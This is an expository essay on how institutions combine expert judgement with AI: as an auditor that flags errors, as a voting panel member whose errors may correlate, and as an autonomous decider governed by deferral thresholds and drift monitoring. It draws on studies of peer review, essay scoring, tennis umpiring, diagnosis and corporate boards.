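Peer review has provided a test with far more decisions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI research conference. Software commented on about half of the 44,831 reviews of submitted papers. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a chain of five language models checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.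 Only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them. The check cost about 50 cents per review.

Of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted 12,222 of 69,836 suggestions, or about 18%. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked these 100 from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the result is weak evidence about the average review.

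The software checked how reviewers explained their judgements and had no access to their scores. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Better explanations help researchers whose papers are under review, but the experiment couldn't show whether the conference chose better papers, because nobody knows which papers deserved a place.

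### Sending the alert to someone else

Another person is sometimes better placed to reconsider a decision than the expert who made it. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate study, and pays trained readers to score its essays. Two readers per essay give more reliable scores than one, but cost twice as much. In 2008, according to the test-preparation company PowerScore, ETS began using its essay-scoring software, e-rater, to check a single reader. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure, in which the machine's score never counted towards the result. If the human and machine scores were close, the human score stood. If they weren't, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, bringing in another reader if these differed by more than a point.

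ETS had tested the idea beforehand on 5,950 people who had taken the writing section twice. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, report how well different ways of scoring one sitting predicted the result of the other, for which two people had read each essay:

| Method | Human readings per essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
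| Two readers | 2 | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One reader | 1 | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One reader, checked by e-rater | About 1.15 | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| One reader's score combined with e-rater's | 1 | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Having a second reader score every essay raised agreement within half a point by 3.7 percentage points. The AI check raised it by 2.6 points and needed a second reader for only about 15% of essays. It also avoids the problem Penda had, because the first reader never has to accept that they were wrong.

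Combining the two scores did better still without any second reader, which made it hard to defend using the software only as a check. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for counting the machine's score. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* describes such a rule, which makes e-rater a partner. ETS averages the human and machine scores if they closely agree and otherwise uses two human scores. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has been more cautious, writing in Tes that AI is promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but far from ready to take over high-stakes marking.

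### How being checked changes the expert

The formula treats the number of errors as fixed, but people who know that software will check their work might take less care, because it will catch their mistakes, or more care, because it will expose them.

Professional tennis allows an unusually clean test. A camera system called Hawk-Eye records where each ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, whatever the umpires called. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and a screen showed Hawk-Eye's answer to the whole stadium. That answer was binding, so umpires couldn't reject a correction as a doctor can dismiss an alert. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared the umpires' first calls in 109 men's singles matches before challenges began with those in 589 matches afterwards. These are the errors per 100 balls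 that landed within 100 millimetres of a line:

| | Out balls called "in" | In balls called "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calls, without challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| First calls, with challenges | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Errors left after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Total errors fell by almost five per 100 calls, mostly because of corrections. Umpires' first calls also improved slightly, but after Almog and colleagues adjusted for differences between matches, the improvement was 1.1 percentage points and could have been due to chance. They found no sign that umpires had become careless overall.

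The mix of errors shifted, though. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share that umpires wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls just inside the line, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more embarrassing to correct. Reversing a wrong "in" call normally settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide in front of the crowd whether to award the point or replay it.

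Umpires' behavior within matches supports this explanation. After a public reversal, umpires shifted their next close calls away from the mistake they had just made, especially when it had been a wrong "out". The comparison between matches is less secure, because tournaments adopted challenges at different times and not at random. When Almog and colleagues limited that comparison to tournaments with data from before and after adoption, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. They note that two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system also found umpires adjusting their decisions.

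Whether such a shift matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Almog and colleagues calculate that if an uncorrected wrong "in" does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out", the umpires' response makes the system less valuable than its corrections alone would suggest. By the same logic, radiologists might recall more women if their hospital audits only the scans they have cleared.

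AI checks can also teach the experts being checked. During the Penda study, the share of visits in which the first response to any entry was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. That is plausible, but the clinicians also began writing longer notes, and they may partly have learned what to type to avoid alerts.

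### Alert fatigue

People who get too many alerts start to ignore them, including the correct ones. This alert fatigue links detection and acceptance, which the formula treats separately. Suppose the doctor with 30 wrong diagnoses gets a more sensitive system, which raises the number of correct alerts from 20 to 24 and the number of false ones from 10 to 40. If the doctor then accepts only half of the correct alerts, the yield drops from 16 to 12, even though the system detects more errors.

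Penda ran into alert fatigue during testing, when early versions of its system raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing how the clinics took notes, so Penda raised the threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature. There was also a technical fault: acknowledging a red alert could trigger a new check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert. The ICLR system tried to prevent fatigue by using one of its models to delete nitpicking comments before reviewers saw them. Reviewers who received fewer suggestions also took up a larger share of them, although those reviews may have had simpler problems.

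Reducing false alerts may not be enough, because the Kenyan officers often didn't fully follow sound advice. Even with its raised threshold, AI Consult began with a red alert in more than a third of visits, which is a lot of interruptions for an officer with patients waiting.

### Errors that raise no alert

An auditor finds an error only when its judgement differs from the expert's. If the doctor and the software make the same wrong diagnosis, no alert appears, and their agreement may make the doctor more confident. At Penda, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final rating for treatment was a green tick, compared with 68% where it was a red alert. The ratings were therefore informative, but a green tick did not reliably mean that the treatment was correct.

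The software and the people it checks share errors partly because the software often learns from those people. In *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, Zhang (2013) warns that a system trained on human scores can inherit the readers' biases. If readers mark down a certain style, so will the software, and the two scores will agree. A bias that only the software has does much less harm when the software is checking human scores. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the e-rater model that checked GRE essays. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed slightly better with scores from human readers alone, presumably because more essays got a second reader.

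Using AI to measure whether an AI auditor works has the same problem. GPT-4.1's grading of the Penda records showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grading. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1's figure may be larger because clinicians had written those notes in response to feedback from a similar model.

An AI auditor also relies on the information the expert collected. AI Consult works only from the clinician's notes, so it can't detect a symptom that nobody asked about. By the time it checks a prescription, it also has the clinician's diagnosis, and language models tend to move towards a doctor's conclusion when they are given one. Penda staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. In three, AI Consult could not have helped, because the clinician had never entered the crucial detail or the patient had left too early. In three others,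 the software had the notes and still suggested nothing safer, including for a woman in early pregnancy whose clinician prescribed a drug she should not have taken.

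## What does AI add as a voting member of a panel?

Unlike an auditor's alert, which the expert can dismiss, an AI partner's judgement counts towards the decision even if the expert disagrees. For example, the Educational Testing Service began averaging e-rater's essay scores with those of its human readers. How much a panel gains from an AI member depends mainly on how the panel combines its members' judgements and how often they make the same mistakes.

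### Rules for combining judgements

Suppose an expert catches 80% of patients with a disease, an AI catches 85%, and each correctly clears 95% of healthy people. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is as likely to miss a patient the expert caught as one the expert missed.

One rule is to flag a patient if either judge does. The panel then misses a sick patient only if both judges do (20% × 15% = 3%), so its sensitivity is 97%. But it clears a healthy person only if both judges do (95% × 95%), so specificity falls to 90.25% and false alarms almost double. Another rule is to flag a patient only if both judges do. This cuts false alarms to one in 400 healthy people, a specificity of 99.75%, but lowers sensitivity to 68%, worse than either judge alone. The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

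Another option is to accept the answer when the expert and the AI agree and ask a second expert when they don't. If the second expert is as good as the first and errs independently, sensitivity is 91.2% and specificity 99.3%, both better than either judge alone. The second expert reviews 29% of the sick patients and 9.5% of the healthy ones. A majority vote of the same three judges gives identical results, but the second expert has to review every case.

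A panel can also average its members' judgements, giving more accurate members more weight. Averaging yes-or-no votes takes more than two, because the heavier of two always wins. Averaging works better with scores. If the expert puts the chance of disease at 30% and the AI puts it at 60%, the average is 45%, or 50% if the AI counts double.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compares such rules on the task of identifying members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision, meaning that 93.0% of the speakers they flagged were members of the public. Accepting a flag from either of two classifiers found the largest share of the members of the public, 85.4%. A majority vote of three gave the best balance between precision and the share found.

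### When judges make the same mistakes

Real judges' errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. It works the same way for two judges who miss the same disease:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

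Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated. In the example, the first term is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. With ρ = 0.5 the second term adds 0.07, so both judges miss about 10% of sick patients instead of 3%. The sensitivity of the "either flags" rule falls from 97% to about 90%. If the false alarms are correlated to the same degree, the rules compare like this:

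| Rule | Sensitivity, ρ = 0 | Specificity, ρ = 0 | Sensitivity, ρ = 0.5 | Specificity, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 97.0% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Both flag | 68.0% | 99.8% | 75.1% | 97.4% |
| Second expert if they disagree | 91.2% | 99.3% | 86.9% | 97.1% |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the second expert's errors are unrelated to the others'. Correlated errors make all the rules perform more like a single judge. They can't push the sensitivity of the "either flags" rule below the AI's 85%, since two judges can't both miss more patients than the better one misses. But if the rule's sensitivity falls to 85%, the expert's vote adds false alarms without catching any more patients.

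The best-known argument for panels is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each of M voters is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(M, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k larger than M/2,

where M is odd and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. If p is above one half, this probability rises towards certainty as the panel grows. Voters who are right 70% of the time give a correct majority 78% of the time in a panel of three and 90% in a panel of nine. If p is below one half, a bigger panel is worse.

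Correlated errors take away much of the accuracy gained by majority voting. The three classifiers in the council study were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Human panels have the same problem. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Simulated committees of these participants reached 70.5%, but would have reached 75.6% with independent errors.

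### Do people and AI make different mistakes?

An AI member is most useful if it fails on different cases from its human colleagues. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace such differences to the information each has and how each processes it. A radiologist may have talked to the patient or read the medical record, while the software has only the image. Even with the same information, software can pick up tiny variations in huge amounts of data, whereas people understand more about how the world works and can learn from a few examples. Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of different information by having people estimate house prices with help from a model. Only the people could see a photograph of each house, and together they did better than either alone. They saw the model's estimate before deciding, so it was advice rather than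 a vote, but a voting panel could draw on the same difference.

The largest test of human–AI diagnostic panels, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had provided 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases, and the researchers asked five language models to each list the five most probable diagnoses for every case. Software then combined the lists. A diagnosis earned 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on how accurate that list's source had been on a separate set of cases.

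Suppose a physician lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, while a model lists pneumonia first and heart failure second. With equal weights, pneumonia wins with 1.5 points, although the physician thought pulmonary embolism was more likely.

One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models outscored the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In about a third of those cases, an individual physician had listed it. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

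When a physician and a model were both wrong, they named the same wrong disease less often than two models did. Wrong answers were therefore spread over many diseases, while correct answers all went to the same one. This advantage is smaller in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a patient, because only one wrong answer is possible.

Zöller and colleagues formed these panels by combining answers that people had already recorded, so no physicians sat on them. The platform's editors may have left out very easy and very difficult cases, and Zöller and colleagues regard the measured gain as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Adding a physician helped the best of them least, so a current model would probably gain less from a physician's vote.

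### A vote compared with advice

An institution with one expert and one AI can use the AI as an assistant or as a partner. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using data from ten earlier experiments, with over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopy images, fake videos, rearrest and other subjects. Each experiment had recorded people's decisions with and without AI advice. The paper simulates a partner by pairing each unaided decision with the AI's and, where they differ, using another person's unaided decision to break the tie.

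The partner arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. The difference arose in the third or so of cases where the person and the AI disagreed:

| | AI as assistant | AI as partner |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% adopted the AI's answer | 71% of tie-breakers chose the AI's answer |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% kept their own answer | 47% of tie-breakers chose the first person's answer |

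People with an AI adviser mostly kept their own answer, which protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject good advice. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend. They were worse at catching the AI's errors, presumably because cases that mislead software often mislead people too, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so tie-breaking still worked better overall.

In the earlier example, where the doctor alone scored 70 out of 100 and the AI alone scored 80, these rates would give a final score of about 75 with the AI as an assistant and about 79 with a tie-breaker, which is still no better than the AI alone.

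The partner arrangement takes more staff time, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. It also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right only 51% of the time, so their tie-breaks were close to chance, and advice with certain kinds of explanation beat the partner rule. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping the best experts for tie-breaks, since they are scarce and most cases don't need one. In their simulation, though, the tie-breakers didn't know the case was in dispute. A senior doctor who knew might look harder, or might recall the patient to be safe.

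### Several copies of one model are not several votes

Software is cheap to run, so an institution might be tempted to add many AI voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine language models from seven companies. Their task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey statistics:

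effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 amount to 2.18 votes. Adding more models at that correlation can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Nine copies of the same model, with errors correlated at 0.9, would amount to 1.1 votes.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. By the same formula, human annotators supplied between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three tests, although this comparison favors the humans because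 other people's answers defined what was correct.

Zöller and colleagues had more success with panels of models. Their five models together clearly beat each single model at including the right disease in a list of five possibilities, but only matched the best model at ranking it first. Extra models therefore seem more useful for suggesting possibilities than for settling on an answer.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though no public information links the two models. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so better models won't necessarily make better panels. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing models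 from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading their judgements. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method it rose slightly. It is usually better to choose a second model for its accuracy than for its difference from the first.

A panel's accuracy also has a limit under any voting rule, because a panel that chooses among its members' answers is wrong whenever all of them are. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models in a group failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. There was no such limit on a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, because at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. An institution can't work out this limit from correlations between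 pairs of models, so it has to count the cases that every member gets wrong.

Some medical systems have one model play a whole team of specialists. *AI Consilium* tests panels of this kind, with no physician voting. Each of eight models wrote a separate opinion for each specialist role, then reviewed and revised these into one report. The joint report scored higher than the main specialist's opinion alone, especially on identifying the patient's most important problems. The discussion may explain the improvement, but so may the extra attempts, since repeated sampling and self-criticism can improve a model's answers without simulated specialists. The choice of model mattered more than the format of its reports. *AI Consilium* also warns against treating consensus as a measure of quality, because pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view.

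If an institution gives five models and two doctors one vote each, then whenever the models make the same mistake, they outvote the doctors. The institution can avoid this by counting related models as one voter, weighted by their measured accuracy.

### Keeping the AI's vote independent

An AI vote adds little if the model has already seen the doctor's opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then again after reading a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, while instructed to do its own analysis. The share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

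When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, all 21 model versions became more likely to include it, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain is copying. When the list left it out, 14 of the 21 did significantly worse, and the average drop was 5.4 points. The size of the drop depends heavily on the model: GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting lost none.

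The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the misleading clinician's proposed steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. Running one model several times did help here. When Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the repetition of potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. Repeated runs can remove errors that a model makes only occasionally, but not those it makes nearly every time.

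Recording the AI's answer before it sees any human opinion keeps people from steering it when it reads a scan, but not fully when it works from a doctor's notes. Independence matters among the human members too, although AI advice doesn't always lead people to make the same errors. In *Tool and Trainer?*, participants who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors than those without it, and gained more from a majority vote.

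### Reviewers without a vote

An AI can sit on a panel without having any power. One way to test this is to change the AI's verdict while keeping everyone else's the same. If the result can change under the panel's rules, the AI's vote counts. If the result can change only when the AI's view persuades a person, its role is advisory. If neither can happen, its seat is symbolic.

By this test, AI reviewers had no vote in their first full-scale use at a major scientific conference, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI worked from the paper itself, so its judgement was independent of the other reviewers', but its review carried no score or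 recommendation. It replaced no human reviewer. The reviews cost less than a dollar each and took less than a day to produce.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system by planting 783 errors in published papers. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, especially spotting technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, and the most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would struggle to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would have caught. A second vote is valuable when its errors differ from the first in this way. Yet only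 13.8% of these reviewers and committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% said that it had not.

The people who decide on papers may not want an AI vote. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (Arous, Kennard and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 27 area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews of each paper and recommend a decision. The chairs wanted help with chasing late reviewers and sorting the arguments in long reviews, but they wanted to make the judgement themselves. However, the interviews took place in 2023, and the study couldn't test how many chairs would have accepted a tool that makes the decision, because none of the designs they were shown included one.

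The interviews also suggest that an AI review without a score might carry more weight than the organisers intended. When reviewers disagreed, 18 of the 27 area chairs relied on long, detailed reviews with concrete evidence, which AI systems produce easily. An explicit vote with a known weight would at least make the AI's influence visible.

### A seat on the board

Company boards are panels too, and a few have given AI a formal vote. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI called SKAI to its board in 2025. According to the fund's chief executive, SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. The country is now overhauling the $96 billion fund after a corruption scandal (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks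 the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*).

Most boards that use AI give it a much smaller role than that of a voting member. Lloyds Banking Group, the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work, uses it to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings. Other boards use software to generate arguments against a proposed acquisition, but don't give it a vote.

Formulas for combining votes are little help to a corporate board. A hospital can estimate an AI's error rate by comparing its diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, and weight its vote accordingly. A board seldom learns whether a merger it rejected would have succeeded, so it has no error rate for weighting an AI's vote.

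The main objection to giving an AI a vote is legal. An AI cannot bear a director's personal responsibility, and *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports a South African legal consultancy's warning that human directors can't escape theirs by relying on one. Directors who adopt an AI's output as their own decision risk losing the business judgement rule, which protects them from liability for honest, informed decisions that turn out badly. The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li is more open to the idea. In an article reviewed in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026), Li argues that an AI could effectively fill a decision-making role much like a human director's.

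An AI director would make no difference on many votes, because one vote matters only when the others are almost evenly split. Suppose six human directors and one AI pass a motion by four votes to three, with the AI in favour. The human directors were evenly split, so only three people who can be held accountable for the decision supported it. Birchall cites an executive at a fund-services firm who says that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is usually the chair's job. Those boards may never have given AI a seat, but they in effect gave it the deciding vote.

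## When is AI's output adopted without an expert reading the case?

An autonomous AI judge decides alone, whereas an AI that votes on a panel shares the decision with people who have looked at the case. Autonomous AI has a few permitted uses in medicine: screening people with diabetes for eye disease, reporting some normal chest X-rays and, in the US state of Utah, renewing prescriptions. A mammography system gained certification in September 2026. Lenders and insurers also let software settle many routine applications.

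In arrangements that work, the software does one narrow task for a defined group of people, a deferral rule passes uncertain cases to an expert, and somebody monitors the results so that the work returns to people if performance drops. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes that AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and assist on the rest, rather than only support a clinician who decides every case, as is usual.

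### How a deferral rule works

The software first checks that the case falls within its scope, for example that the patient is an adult and the image is sharp enough. As in the mammogram example, it then scores how likely the disease is. If the score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, the software decides the case itself. Otherwise, it sends the case to an expert.

Suppose a clinic uses thresholds of 0.10 and 0.85 to screen 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The expert catches 80% of the sick people they examine and clears 95% of the healthy ones.

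| Score | People | With the disease | Who decides | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 600 | 3 | Software clears them | 3 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.85 | 340 | 40 | Expert | 8 | 15 |
| Above 0.85 | 60 | 57 | Software flags them | 0 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | | 11 | 18 |

An expert who examined all 1,000 people at the same error rates would miss 20 and raise 45 false alarms. Deferral makes fewer errors of both kinds, and the expert reads only about a third of the cases. But this comparison overstates deferral's advantage because it assumes the expert is just as accurate in the middle band, which contains the difficult cases. If the expert catches only 70% of the sick people there and clears 90% of the healthy ones, deferral's totals rise to 15 misses and 33 false alarms.

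Moving a threshold trades the expert's time against errors. If the clinic raised the lower threshold to 0.20, the software might clear another 100 people, 5 of them sick. The expert would have caught 4 of those 5, so the clinic would save 100 examinations but miss 4 more sick people.

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when machines that read printed characters should hand over a case. If handing over a case is d times as bad as an error, where d is a fraction, the machine should hand over every case where its chance of being wrong is greater than d. With d = 0.05, it keeps only the cases where it is at least 95% likely to be right.

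This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 5% of the people who score 0.05 have the disease. Even a calibrated system will sometimes give a sick person a very low score, and no expert will review that case, because a deferral rule sends only the middle scores to an expert.

### Taking the expert's errors into account

Chow's rule considers only the machine's uncertainty. Some cases are as hard for the expert as for the software, and handing those over uses the expert's time for little gain. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel therefore trained a model to allow for the errors of the person who would receive the case, an approach they called learning to defer. In its simplest form, the training minimises the average of

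(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ([expert wrong] + c)

Here r is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides, each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of the expert's time. The model learns to defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by enough to justify that cost. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a training method that is guaranteed, given enough data, to approach the best possible division of cases between model and expert.

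Both methods require building or retraining the model, which a hospital that buys finished software usually can't do. Google researchers addressed this with CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC doesn't change the diagnostic software or process the images. It needs the software's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome for each of a set of past cases. From these it estimates the score ranges in which clinicians did better than the software, and it sends new cases in those ranges to a clinician.

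On chest X-rays from people checked for tuberculosis, CoDoC cut false alarms by 5% to 15% without adding missed cases, for three of the five commercial systems tested. On British mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25% compared with double reading, again without adding missed cases, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Both results come from simulations on old records. Clinicians who know the software has already taken out the easy cases may read the others differently, and the ranges CoDoC learned at one hospital may not suit another.

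### Automating a case or assisting with it

A deferral rule doesn't settle whether the expert who receives a case should also see the AI's score. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) considers deferral and showing the score together. The method mainly requires measuring how often people reach the right answer at each level of the AI's prediction when they can see that prediction. It doesn't need a theory of why people respond as they do, so it covers both people who trust the AI too little and people who stop making an effort.

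Suppose an AI gives a claim a 95% chance of being true, and its predictions are calibrated. Accepting the prediction gives the right answer 95% of the time. If people who see the prediction are right only 91% of the time, because they sometimes overrule it, the institution should automate such claims. If the AI gives a claim a 60% chance and people are right 72% of the time, a person should decide. When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the rule is to automate a case with predicted probability x if

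max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

where V(x) is people's accuracy when they see x.

Agarwal and colleagues used an online fact-checking experiment to study when to automate decisions. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from automation, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. This makes sense because people see only the uncertain predictions under this policy, and a prediction close to 50% carries little information.

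An earlier experiment with radiologists, whose errors can do more harm than those of online fact-checkers, had a similar result. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz concluded that, unless radiologists could correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, the best arrangement would assign cases to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. Both results favour deferral over using AI as an assistant when the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

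### Noticing when performance drops

An autonomous system can get worse without any change to its software, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve older patients. Digital Health Insights lists changing patient populations, data environments and underlying model components as causes of this "drift". An expert who reads every case might notice that something is wrong, but if nobody reads them, the institution has to look for errors deliberately.

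One way to check the software is to have an expert read a random sample of the cases it settled. The sample has to be large because errors are rare. If reviewers check n cleared cases and find no misses, they can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses. In the worked example, 0.5% of the cleared people are sick, so a sample of 300 would contain at least one miss more than three-quarters of the time even if the software's performance had not declined. The clinic would need a much larger sample to distinguish a real decline from bad luck.

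A quicker signal is the share of cases in each band. If a clinic usually sends 34% of its patients to the expert and that share rises to 45% the week after a camera change, the clinic can suspend the software without waiting to learn who was sick. This check fails if the disease starts to look different but the scores stay the same, so it can't replace the sample.

### A scale for clinical autonomy

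Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a five-level scale in November 2026 that separates these arrangements more precisely than the word "autonomous" does:

| Level | Name | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supply information |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend something |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a person must authorise in each case |
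| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Carry out an action within set limits, with no approval for the individual case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt as it goes |

The most important boundary is between A2 and A3, where case-by-case approval ends. A2 requires explicit and informed approval, so a clerk who signs every draft unread wouldn't meet the standard, though Baum and Laux would count that clerk as in the loop. The scale applies to one task and one action at a time, in the setting where people use the software, so the same software can be at A3 when it clears a scan and at A1 when it marks a suspicious one.

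Liu and Liu recommend writing down what each system may do and under which conditions, as a "scope of practice" does for nurses and doctors. They would add a safety case that links each permission to evidence from the setting where the system operates, and controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend actions when the conditions no longer hold. They also stress that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right autonomy level for many tasks. Their article is a viewpoint, and nobody has yet tested whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

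### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Regular examinations catch the damage in time to treat it, but many people with diabetes never have one. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which lets a primary care office screen patients without an eye specialist. An employee photographs both eyes, and the software interprets the photographs without a doctor, reporting either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, or that the patient should return in 12 months.

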